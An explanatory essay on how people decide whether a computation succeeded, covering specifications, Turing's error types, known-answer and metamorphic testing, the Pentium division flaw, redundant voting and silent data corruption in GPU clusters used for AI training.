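# How to tell whether a computation succeeded, from digital computers to AI outputs

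## What it means for a computation to succeed

A computation turns an input into an output by fixed rules, and a computer is a physical device that people use to carry computations out. People mostly use computers to get answers they do not already have, so they cannot simply recognise a right answer. Engineers and mathematicians have developed several ways of deciding whether to believe an answer. They test the machine on problems they have already solved, run the computation again, check the answer with a method that takes less computation, require evidence that the program ran, or prove that the program gives a correct output for every input. These methods establish different things, which the everyday word "succeeded" does not distinguish.

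A small example makes the difference visible. A household is planning two shopping orders, the first for 1 loaf and 2 bottles of oil, the second for 3 loaves and 4 bottles. Shop X charges 5 for a loaf and 7 for a bottle; shop Y charges 6 and 8. With the quantities in one table and the prices in another, the cost of each order at each shop is the product of two matrices, a matrix being a rectangular table of numbers:

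$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of the product is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adding the results. The first order costs 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 at shop X and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 at shop Y. The second costs 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 at X and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 at Y. The calculation takes eight multiplications and four additions, and anyone can confirm it by hand. The same operation, on far larger matrices, makes up most of the arithmetic inside a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems.

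### Three questions behind one word

A specification defines which outputs count as correct for each input. Here it is the row-by-column rule, which allows exactly one output for these two matrices. Other specifications allow more than one. For example, if the task is to name a shop where the second order costs less than 60, either shop is a correct answer. An execution is one physical run of a program on one input. Using these two terms, we can divide "Did the computation succeed?" into three questions.

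1. Did the machine carry out the program?
2. Does the program meet its specification?
3. Does the specification match what the user wanted?

Suppose the machine returns 59 instead of 43. In binary, 43 is 101011 and 59 is 111011, so one faulty memory cell could cause this error even if the program is correct. Now suppose the machine returns 5, 12, 21 and 32. A program that multiplied the two matrices entry by entry would produce these numbers on any working machine. Even the correct product can lead the household to choose the more expensive shop. According to the product, the two orders together come to 62 at shop X and 72 at shop Y. But if X charges 15 for delivery and Y delivers free, the household pays 77 at X when it could have paid 72 at Y. In this case the machine and the program both worked correctly, and the error is in the specification, which left out delivery.

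Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, make much the same distinctions, comparing the execution with the design, the design with the specification, and the specification with the intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* makes finer distinctions, with six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution. It illustrates the first two with a phone app for a customer who wants to stop annoying calls from call centres. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every set number of days, and block calls from those numbers. If a call centre rings from a new number, the call will get through even though the app meets its specification.

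Whether a machine carried out a program can depend on which form of the program one means. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and another program, the compiler, translates it into machine code that the processor can execute. Floridi and colleagues consider a case in which the source code is correct and the hardware is sound, but the compiler is faulty. The result is wrong, and they blame the compiler. The machine followed the machine code faithfully but departed from the source code.

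A specification also differs from a description of the machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Raymond Turner distinguishes the two by what people correct after a mismatch. People correct a description that doesn't match the system, but they correct the system when it doesn't match its specification. Turner concedes that this is an idealisation. Engineers sometimes revise the specification instead, because the system would be too expensive or physically impossible to build, or because the specification never expressed what the client wanted.

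### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to the objection that machines cannot make mistakes by saying that it confuses errors of functioning with wrong answers. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults by discussing abstract machines, which Turing called "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects". Abstract machines cannot break down, by definition, so in that sense the objection is true.

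A machine can make an error of conclusion only if somebody has attached a meaning to its output signals. If the signals stand for equations or English sentences, the machine makes such an error when it types a false one. Turing gives the crude example of a machine that types "0 = 1" repeatedly. His more serious example is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, which means generalising from observed instances. He wrote, "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results."

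Earlier in the paper he gave a human example. Most English children decide, from the people they have met, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children haven't malfunctioned. They generalised from a narrow sample, which is a risk of induction even for a careful reasoner. A machine that works by induction can therefore have sound hardware and a correct program and still give a false answer now and then. One false answer is poor evidence that such a machine is broken, and finding no fault in the hardware gives little reason to trust its next answer. This applies to programs that learn from data, and for many of their tasks nobody has been able to write a complete specification.

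Turing's two kinds of error do not correspond to the three questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes errors of conclusion as cases in which a correct abstract machine fails at the task people gave it, for instance because the specification misstates what users require. That is broader than Turing's own text, in which a machine commits an error of conclusion when it produces a false proposition. Under his definition, both errors can occur together. If a burnt-out part makes an adding machine type "1 + 2 = 7", the fault is an error of functioning and the false output it causes is an error of conclusion.

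### From numbers to voltages and back

When we call something an error of functioning, we assume that a physical device's behavior can match or fail to match an abstract rule. It is not obvious how it can, since the device contains voltages and the rule is about numbers. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) offers an account of how the two are linked, using the example of a digital computer that adds 01 and 10 (1 and 2 in binary).

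The user first encodes the two numbers. By the designers' convention a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0, so one part of the hardware receives the pattern low, high and another the pattern high, low. Then the physical state evolves: currents flow, voltages change, and the device settles into a new state. Finally the user decodes that state by the convention for outputs, and reads high, high as 11, which is 3. There is also a route that involves no hardware. On paper, the right-hand column gives 1 + 0 = 1 with nothing to carry, the left-hand column gives 0 + 1 = 1, and the sum is again 11. The device has computed correctly if both routes end in the same place. Horsman and colleagues write this as

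$$|m'_{\mathbf{p}} - m_{\mathbf{p}'}| < \varepsilon$$

where $m'_{\mathbf{p}}$ is the result of the abstract rule, $m_{\mathbf{p}'}$ is the result decoded from the device, and $\varepsilon$ is the discrepancy that the user will tolerate. For an adder on whole numbers the user wants no discrepancy at all. For an analogue device, or for arithmetic with rounding, some tolerance is unavoidable.

An experimenter who tests a theory follows both routes and compares them. The user of a computer follows only the physical one, because the user does not yet have the abstract result. Horsman and colleagues therefore make it their central condition that a device can serve as a computer only if people have a theory of how it works, have tested that theory, and trust it for inputs and programs they never tested. A two-bit adder has only sixteen possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer could test them all.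 An adder for 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Hardware designers avoid this problem by testing the parts. They test each kind of logic gate (a small circuit for one operation, such as AND) on its inputs until they trust a theory of that gate. They also develop and test a theory of how gates behave in combination. If both theories hold, every program made of those gates will run correctly on every input that fits in the machine, so designers don't have to repeat the experiments for each program. Without such a theory, it is much harder to predict new answers from those already observed. Turing mentions a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and returned one sixteen-figure number when given another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the answer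 for an untried number.

Horsman and colleagues don't say how much testing justifies the trust, and they take no position on how scientists come to accept a theory. But their account does show that the trust extends to how the output is read. They recall the OPERA experiment, which announced in 2011 that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. An unexpected cable connection had put a wrong time stamp on the detections, so the error lay in the physicists' description of the outcome and not in relativity. The computing equivalent is a decoding error. If the user of the adder took a high voltage to mean 0, they would read the same final state as 00, even though nothing inside the device had changed.

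The account also covers the user's intention. In the 2014 paper's example, six friends use a calculator to split a £50 restaurant bill. Someone must first turn the social problem into the division 50/6, a step the paper calls embedding. The calculator shows 8.33 followed by more threes. The division is right, but if each friend pays £8.33, the restaurant receives £49.98, two pence less than the bill. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) treats this step separately. It distinguishes the user's problem from the computer's model of that problem and requires the two to agree, again within a tolerance. It adds that a suitable translation may not exist, because some problems are not computable.

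### Whether a design mistake is a miscomputation

Philosophers disagree about which of these failures count as miscomputation. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, use the term broadly and treat malfunction as one type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their classification as conceptual errors, in which the requirements contradict each other; material errors, in which a program violates its specification; and performable errors, in which faulty hardware interferes. It would be a conceptual error to require the product of the two shopping matrices and also require every entry to be even, since the product contains the odd numbers 19 and 43. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry would be a material error, and the faulty memory cell would cause a performable one.

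The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that design mistakes should not count as miscomputations. He starts from the mechanistic account of computation, on which a system computes because it contains a mechanism that turns input strings into output strings by a general rule. If all the parts of that mechanism work, he holds, an error by someone outside it, such as a programmer, cannot make it miscompute. On a more radical version of the view, there are only hardware malfunctions and design errors, with no separate category of miscomputation.

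Floridi, Fresco and Primiero describe a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. They deny that the software malfunctions, because it computes addition perfectly, and attribute the error to the designer. This is close to Dewhurst's verdict on the machine, and it is consistent with the earlier classification only because miscomputation there includes more than malfunction. In Dewhurst's favour, the same run would be faultless if the programmer had wanted a sum, and it seems strange that the programmer's intention should decide whether a circuit computed properly. Against him, a person who needed 12 and received 7 has good reason to say the computation went wrong.

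Both sides agree on what happened in the machine and on who made the mistake, so their dispute is largely about the word "miscomputation". The definition still matters in practice. An assurance that "no miscomputation occurred" means far less in Dewhurst's sense than in Fresco and Primiero's, because it doesn't rule out design mistakes. Hardware faults and design mistakes also need different remedies. A technician can replace a faulty chip, but if the design is wrong, the new chip will return 7 just as the old one did. Floridi and colleagues cite a 2008 patch for the online game *EVE Online* that used a file with the same name as the file Windows computers needed to start. Several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the patch had the same defect, so comparing copies would not have revealed it.

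### Deterministic programs and checkers

Whether a second run can expose an error depends partly on whether the program is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever the input and all recorded conditions are the same. A program that prints the time of day gives a new output every minute, but it is deterministic if the clock reading is one of those conditions.

The faulty multiplication program returns 7 every time, so determinism doesn't guarantee correctness. Correctness doesn't require determinism either. Turing imagined a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, a mechanical calculator that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. When asked for π, the computer picks at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. If the specification accepts any answer within 0.03 of π, all five are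 correct. If the tolerance is 0.005, only 3.14 is correct, and the program is right 55 per cent of the time.

A checker is a program that takes an input and a proposed output and decides whether the output is correct. It is usually simpler than the program that produced the output. For the shopping matrices, the simplest checker recalculates all four entries and compares them with the proposed ones. It will reject the matrix with 59 in place of 43, and the one with entries 5, 12, 21 and 32, without having to determine whether a memory cell or a programmer caused the error. It will accept 19, 22, 43 and 50, even though the household that forgot about delivery will still choose the more expensive shop.

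## Testing a machine on problems whose answers are known

To test whether a program multiplies matrices correctly, a tester can run it on the two shopping tables and see whether it returns 19, 22, 43 and 50. In a known-answer test like this, the tester gets the right answer beforehand from a source other than the program, then compares the program's output with it. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output is right. Here the oracle is a hand calculation, but it could also be a published table or a trusted older program.

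The choice of inputs matters even in this small case. The faulty program that multiplies entry by entry will pass every test if the tester tries only diagonal matrices, which have zeros everywhere except on the line from top left to bottom right. For these matrices, its rule and the correct rule give the same result. The fault shows up with the shopping tables, where the program returns 5 instead of 19.

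The expected answers must be right too. If they are wrong, the tester will reject correct programs, as also happens in tests of AI-written code. *Numerical Computation Guide* (2017), a manual from the software company Oracle, advises testers of functions that convert between number bases to use algorithms "utterly different" from those the functions are likely to use. Two programs that use the same method can share the same mistake. The program that supplies the answers can be slow, as long as it is simple enough to trust.

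### How NIST tests encryption software

Encryption suits known-answer tests well because an encryption standard usually allows only one output for each key and message. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) uses a secret key to turn one 128-bit block into another. The standard's example uses the bytes 00, 01, 02 and so on up to 0f as the key, and the bytes 00, 11, 22 and so on up to ff as the input block. Given these, any correct implementation must return a block that begins 69 c4 e0 d8.

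In July 1995, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart set up a programme to validate implementations of cryptographic algorithms. Accredited outside laboratories do the testing, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*. *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification* (Celi and Hammett, 2026) sets out a draft of the current automated protocol, which has four steps.

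1. The product under test registers with a server, listing the algorithms and key lengths it supports.
2. The server sends it a set of test cases, for example keys and blocks to encrypt.
3. The product processes the cases and returns its answers.
4. The server reports which answers are correct.

Some cases use random data, and others use fixed data chosen to exercise particular parts of the cipher. A separate Monte Carlo test runs the cipher in a long chain. In its simplest form, the product encrypts a block, encrypts the result, and continues for 1,000 encryptions. It then uses the last output to change the key and starts again, for 100 rounds in all. One wrong output among the 100,000 will almost certainly alter every output after it, so the server can detect the error from the last output of each round.

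NIST publishes files of correct answers. Developers may use them for informal checks, but NIST warns that these checks do not replace validation. One good reason is that a program could pass by looking up stored copies of the published answers and would fail on nearly every other input.

A product can pass validation and still break a rule of the standard. Celi and Hammett list requirements that the tests don't cover. One is that AES-GCM, a widely used encryption mode, needs a fresh starting value for each message under the same key, since an eavesdropper can exploit a repeated one. Another is the limit on how much data one key may encrypt in a different mode. Testing that limit would require the server to send too much data.

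Test data can also have gaps among the ordinary cases. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement of Test Vectors used in Cryptographic Algorithm Validation*, Simos, Mekesis and colleagues checked whether NIST's test data included every combination of values for any two, three or four input parameters. Some sets did not, and the researchers added cases until every pair of values appeared. Covering every pair still leaves most inputs untested, since AES with a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and block, or about 10⁷⁷.

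### When testing can be complete

Some functions have few enough inputs for a tester to try them all. A function of one 32-bit number, such as a single-precision square root, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A machine that tests a million inputs a second will finish in 72 minutes, and one that tests a billion a second will finish in under five seconds. The tester also needs the right answer for each input, which a slow, simple program can supply.

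Each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases to test. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. At the same rate, a function of two 64-bit numbers, like the adder in the previous section, would take about 10²² years.

A tester can show that a deterministic function with a 32-bit input contains no errors by trying all 4.3 billion possible inputs and checking that every result is correct. But most useful programs take far more than 32 bits of input. For them, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was right when he remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

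Testing every input is enough only if the inputs include everything that affects the output. Some early Intel 386 processors gave wrong results for 32-bit multiplications, but only at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. An engineer who tried every pair of numbers on a cool chip could have missed the fault. A full test of one chip also doesn't rule out defects in another.

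### The Pentium division flaw

Intel released its Pentium processor in 1993. To divide, the chip used a form of long division that produces two binary digits of the quotient per step, where its predecessor, the 486, produced one. At each step it took a digit q, which could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, from a table with 2,048 entries. The leading bits of the divisor d and of the current remainder p determined which entry it used. It then calculated the next remainder as

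$$p_{\text{next}} = 4(p - qd)$$

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that the method works as long as the remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Often, two neighbouring values of the digit q will both keep it in that range. But five table entries that should have held 2 held 0. For a divisor of about 1.125, the largest permitted remainder is about 3. If the current remainder is close to that limit, q = 2 makes the next remainder about 4 × (3 − 2.25) = 3, which is allowed. With q = 0 it is about 12, and no later choice of digits can recover the right quotient.

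The best-known failing division is 4195835/3145727. The correct value begins 1.33382045, but a flawed Pentium returned 1.33373907, an error of about 0.006 per cent, with no indication that anything was wrong. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, found this case after working out Intel's division method from wrong answers others had reported.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, brought the flaw to public attention. His account, *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), begins with a known-answer test. He was counting prime numbers and adding the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. He calculated these unknown sums alongside some values that other mathematicians had already published. On 13 June 1994 he noticed that his count of the primes below 2 × 10¹³ differed from the published count.

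He knew from the test that something was wrong, but not what. He searched his program of some 3,000 lines, found a real bug in his compiler, and for a time believed it was the cause. After he rewrote the code, a new discrepancy appeared on 4 October, this time between a Pentium and a 486. He traced it to one pair of primes, and to the single division 1/824633702441. Over the next weeks he reproduced the error in other software and on two more Pentiums, one of them on display in an office supply store. The error disappeared when he switched off the chip's floating-point unit, the part that does arithmetic on fractions. Intel had found the flaw in its own tests that summer but had not told its customers.

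How often the flaw caused errors depended on what people divided. According to Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, most observers accepted Intel's figure of 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a random pair of numbers, or about one in nine billion. Intel assumed that a spreadsheet user does 1,000 independent divisions a day and would therefore get one inaccurate result in 27,000 years. (The rounded figures give about 24,000 years.) IBM, which sold a competing processor, assumed a higher failure rate and 4.2 million divisions a day, and estimated one error every 24 days. Gwennap objected that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and a repeated division cannot produce a new error.

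Some kinds of numbers are much more likely than random ones to trigger the Pentium's division bug. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) subtracted a millionth from whole numbers below 100, as rounding might do, and divided the results by one another. One division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth.

| Numbers divided | Rate of errors | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 in 9 billion | Intel |
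| Spreadsheet data | 1 in 100 million | IBM |
| Divisors slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe |
| Whole numbers below 100, less a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |

Nicely thought Intel's estimate was somewhat optimistic but closer to the truth than IBM's. After more than a year of sales, none of roughly a million other users had reported an error. Intel still agreed in December 1994 to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

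The cause of the missing entries is disputed. Intel's study, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), blamed a script that copied the table into the chip. *The Pentium Problem*, an account on a Willamette University website, mentions a rival story that someone had produced a faulty proof that the entries would never be needed. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an engineer read the transistors of a flawed chip under a microscope. Sixteen entries were missing, eleven of them harmless, and the gaps followed a mathematical boundary that someone had drawn slightly too low. Pratt had suspected the same mistake in 1995. A copying error is unlikely to follow such a boundary so closely, so the evidence favours a wrong formula, though the formula may have been in the program that Intel called a script.

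Pratt concluded from the missing entries that engineers who try to test every part of a design will write no tests for a part they mistakenly believe no input can reach. Random tests don't depend on such beliefs, but they were unlikely to hit these entries. Edelman shows that a division can reach a missing entry only from the entry directly below it in the table, and only if the divisor has six consecutive 1s in certain positions. He recommends a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on values near the boundaries of the table.

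### How much a series of correct answers establishes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the program gets them all right. Let p be the program's failure rate, meaning the probability that it fails on an input drawn in this way. It gets one input right with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can ask how large p could be before such a result became surprising, say with a probability of only 5 per cent:

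$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this program's rate is below 0.3 per cent, which would also depend on how common bad programs are. The tests must be independent, so running a deterministic program 1,000 times on the same input counts as one test.

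For the Pentium, the formula gives 3 divided by 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 26 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. Pratt estimated that the chip would take 75 minutes to do nine billion divisions, so 26 billion would take less than four hours, plus the time the tester would need to obtain the right answers.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A flawed Pentium had about a 71 per cent chance of passing three billion random divisions, and a tester who saw it pass would have correctly put its failure rate on random divisions below one in a billion. But for Pratt's slightly reduced whole numbers, the rate was one in 400, which is 2.5 million times that bound. People who measure a trained model on a test set face the same restriction.

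A tester who knows which inputs are likely to expose a fault can use those instead of random ones. When Intel sent Nicely replacement chips, he tried billions of divisions with the dangerous bit patterns and found no errors. This is much stronger evidence that the chips were free of this flaw than the same number of correct random divisions would have been.

### Programs without a test oracle

All these tests require someone to be able to get the right answers. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that often nobody can. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning no way to determine whether its output is correct, or if checking the output is too difficult in practice. Many such programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Nicely could compare his count of primes with a published value, but nobody had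 published the sums he was trying to compute.

Weyuker suggested using simple inputs whose answers the tester can work out, or writing a second program to the same specification. In metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, the tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as the specification implies. This requires neither known answers nor a second program.

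For a program that calculates sines, one such relation is sin(x) = sin(π − x). The tester runs the program on, say, 0.7 and π − 0.7 and compares the results. If the program returns 0.6442 for one and 0.6512 for the other, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the sine of 0.7. The comparison needs a small tolerance because a computer can't represent π exactly.

Many functions other than the sine also satisfy the relation f(x) = f(π − x). A program that always returns twice the sine passes this test, since 2 sin(x) = 2 sin(π − x). The tester can catch this error by adding the relation sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x). A program that always returns 0 passes both tests but fails the known-answer test sin(π/2) = 1. Yet a program that calculates sin(5x) by mistake passes all three, even though at x = 0.1 it returns 0.479 instead of 0.0998.

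The shopping example shows that some relations catch faults that others miss. If the household doubles all its quantities, all its costs should double. The faulty program that multiplies entry by entry passes this test. If the household instead lists oil before loaves in both tables, the costs should stay the same, and the correct program again returns 19, 22, 43 and 50. The faulty program returned 5, 12, 21 and 32 for the original tables, but it returns 14, 8, 20 and 18 for the reordered ones. Because these results differ, the tester can reject the program without knowing the correct costs.

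*Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha, Raunak and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to the programs submitted to a NIST competition. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short string of bits, called a hash, and changing any part of the message should change the hash. Two of the paper's tests don't require the tester to know the correct hash. One changes the message and checks that the hash changes. The other changes data beyond the end of the message and checks that the hash stays the same.

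NIST's validation tests use a similar idea when an implementation is allowed to generate some of the values itself. In one AES mode, the product generates a series of counter values that should never repeat. The server has no list of correct values, so it works out from the encrypted message which ones the product used and checks that they are all different and in order. Researchers continue to add tests as they discover new kinds of error. *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms* (Mouha and Celi, 2023) describes a flaw that could let a specially made file run an attacker's code on the victim's device, and introduces a new type of test to detect it.

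### What correct sums leave open

Even if an adding machine has given the right answer to every sum anyone has tried, its answers also fit functions other than addition, as long as some sums remain untested. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), invented a function called quus, which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If every number tried so far is below 57, the machine's answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The tester can rule out quus by trying 68 + 57, for which addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. But another function will agree with addition on this sum and all the earlier ones and differ on a sum that nobody has tried.

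By Nicely's estimate, the Pentium returned wrong division results for about 3 × 10³⁷ of the 2.28 × 10⁴⁷ possible pairs of numbers in its longest format. Until someone noticed an error, the answers people had seen fit both correct division and the function the chip actually computed.

Testers can usually examine more than a machine's answers. They can test its parts, as hardware designers do. A 64-bit adder is often a chain of 64 small circuits, each with only eight possible inputs. A machine that computed quus would need extra circuitry to compare its inputs with 57, and an engineer can see that the adder has none. This is a good reason to expect the next sum to be right, and much better evidence than a long list of earlier sums.

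Kripke mainly asked what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition and not quus, and he denied that pointing to a machine could settle the question. A real machine can handle only numbers up to some size, and it eventually breaks down. If a worn-out adder returns 5 for 68 + 57, we call this a malfunction because we assume that its designers meant it to add. We can't tell from its physical behaviour alone whether it is adding badly or computing some other function well. Appealing to the machine's design therefore depends on what the designers meant, which is the kind of fact Kripke was questioning.

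Turner's account of specifications, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, supports part of this. If people have specified addition, a machine that returns 5 for 68 + 57 is wrong, however consistently it does so. The specification settles which standard applies to the machine, but only if people can mean addition in the first place. The engineer's reply therefore does not refute Kripke's argument about meaning, although an engineer who only wants to predict the next sum can ignore that argument.

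That engineer's greater difficulty is knowing the design, which outputs alone may not reveal. Edelman notes that where two digits are equally acceptable in the Pentium's table, the quotient is the same with either, so correct answers don't show which one the chip uses. Coe worked out the entries in the five flawed columns from the errors, but some entries in the other columns remained ambiguous. Intel's engineers had the design and still believed the table was right. The circuit diagram supports a prediction only if its reader understands the design correctly and the chip matches the diagram.

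## Running the computation again

Suppose a computer returns 19, 22, 59 and 50 for the shopping matrices, and the household doesn't know that the third number should be 43. The household could run the program again on a second computer. If a faulty memory cell caused the error, the second computer will probably return 43. The mismatch shows that at least one run went wrong, but not which one. If the program instead multiplies entry by entry, both computers will return 5, 12, 21 and 32, and the household will see no mismatch.

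A second run tests whether the machine carried out the program. It catches faults that occur independently in the two runs but misses faults that they share, such as a mistake in the program. Two runs on the same chip share all its defects, and even two different flawed Pentiums return the same wrong quotient because both lack the same table entries. Nicely found the discrepancy in October 1994 because his other machine was a 486, which did not have the flaw.

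Independent faults can also produce the same wrong answer by chance, though rarely. The four entries of the product fit into 24 bits, six for each. Suppose each run has a 1 per cent chance of flipping one of those bits, chosen at random. Both runs go wrong in 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, pairs of runs, and they flip the same bit in one of every 24 such pairs. The household would see two matching wrong answers about once in 240,000 pairs.

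### Three machines and a vote

When two runs disagree, a third can settle the disagreement. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed this idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), where he asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. Three machines receive the same input, and a voter returns whichever answer at least two of them give.

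Let each machine fail with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three machines fail. There are three ways to choose two machines that fail while the third works, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. Adding these gives

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3$$

For p = 0.01 this is 0.000298, so the vote fails about 34 times less often than one machine. If p is above one half, the vote fails more often than one machine. The formula slightly overstates the failure rate because it counts any two failures as a failed vote. Two wrong machines may give different answers, and the voter can then report that it found no majority. The formula also assumes that the voter never fails. A voter that errs once in a thousand votes would raise the failure probability to about 0.0013, mostly through its own errors.

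Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose they may not be, and each of the three machines fails on 100 of 10,000 runs. If all three fail on the same 100 runs and give the same wrong answers, the vote is wrong 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single machine. The worst case is when failures always come in pairs, because two failures on the same run are enough to defeat the vote. The machines' 300 failures then spoil 150 runs, or 1.5 per cent. An engineer who knows only that each machine fails with probability p can guarantee only that the vote fails with probability at most 3p/2.

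### Programs written separately

Three copies of one program share all its design mistakes, so some engineers proposed voting among programs that different people wrote to the same specification. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate version they trusted.

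The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 130 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

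By their counts, a vote among three versions picked at random would have had no correct majority on about 37 inputs in a million. That failure rate is 19 times lower than the average single version's, but with independent failures it would have been about one in a million. Defenders of the method objected that a stricter development process would have removed many of the shared faults. That may be so, but an engineer who relies on the formula still has to measure how often the versions fail together, since writing them separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

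### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Independence is a more reasonable assumption for hardware, where repeated runs have become important because faulty chips can produce wrong results without raising any error signal. This is called silent data corruption. Computers add extra bits to stored data to detect and often correct memory errors, but these bits don't protect against a circuit that adds or multiplies wrongly.

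*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few faulty cores (processing units on a chip) per several thousand machines. The paper called these cores "mercurial". Small manufacturing defects make them occasionally give a wrong result, though they otherwise seem fine. In 2025 Meta put the rate of silent faults at about one per thousand devices, and contrasted it with an older rate of one per million for random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. The Google and Meta figures measure different things, so they don't establish a trend.

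Training a large language model can use thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI, for weeks or months. At Meta's rate, about 16 GPUs in a cluster of 16,000 would have a silent fault. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two during Gemini's training.

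*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents detected in 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training jobs and traced to 13 GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. This rate agrees well with Google's estimate, though it counts only detected incidents.

Testing each chip before use misses many faults. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Pre-deployment tests caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 per cent appeared around a year into service. Standard synthetic tests, which run artificial workloads, missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices, partly because many faults depend on the data. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs to a matrix multiplication and found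 that errors occurred only when the numbers lay in certain ranges.

These faults can also look like software bugs. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a GPU corrupted an intermediate table, and the program crashed a few lines later in code that was correct. After such a crash, engineers usually search the code first, as Nicely did, and can lose days or weeks doing so.

### Replaying from a saved state

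A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the program calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss varies with each weight, and uses it to change the weights in a way that should reduce the loss. Training can take months, so engineers avoid repeating all of it as a check. They save the state of the training at intervals, in files called checkpoints, and can rerun any stretch from the checkpoint before it.

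Rerunning training is informative only if the training is deterministic. ByteDance's engineers once started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. According to Zheng and colleagues, the loss jumped in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4, and in four of the later runs it jumped at other steps. A bug in the code would normally appear at the same point each time, so the engineers correctly suspected the hardware. But runs without a fault can also differ if they draw different random numbers or add up results in a different order, which changes the rounding. Unless engineers remove those differences, they can't tell a faulty chip from ordinary variation.

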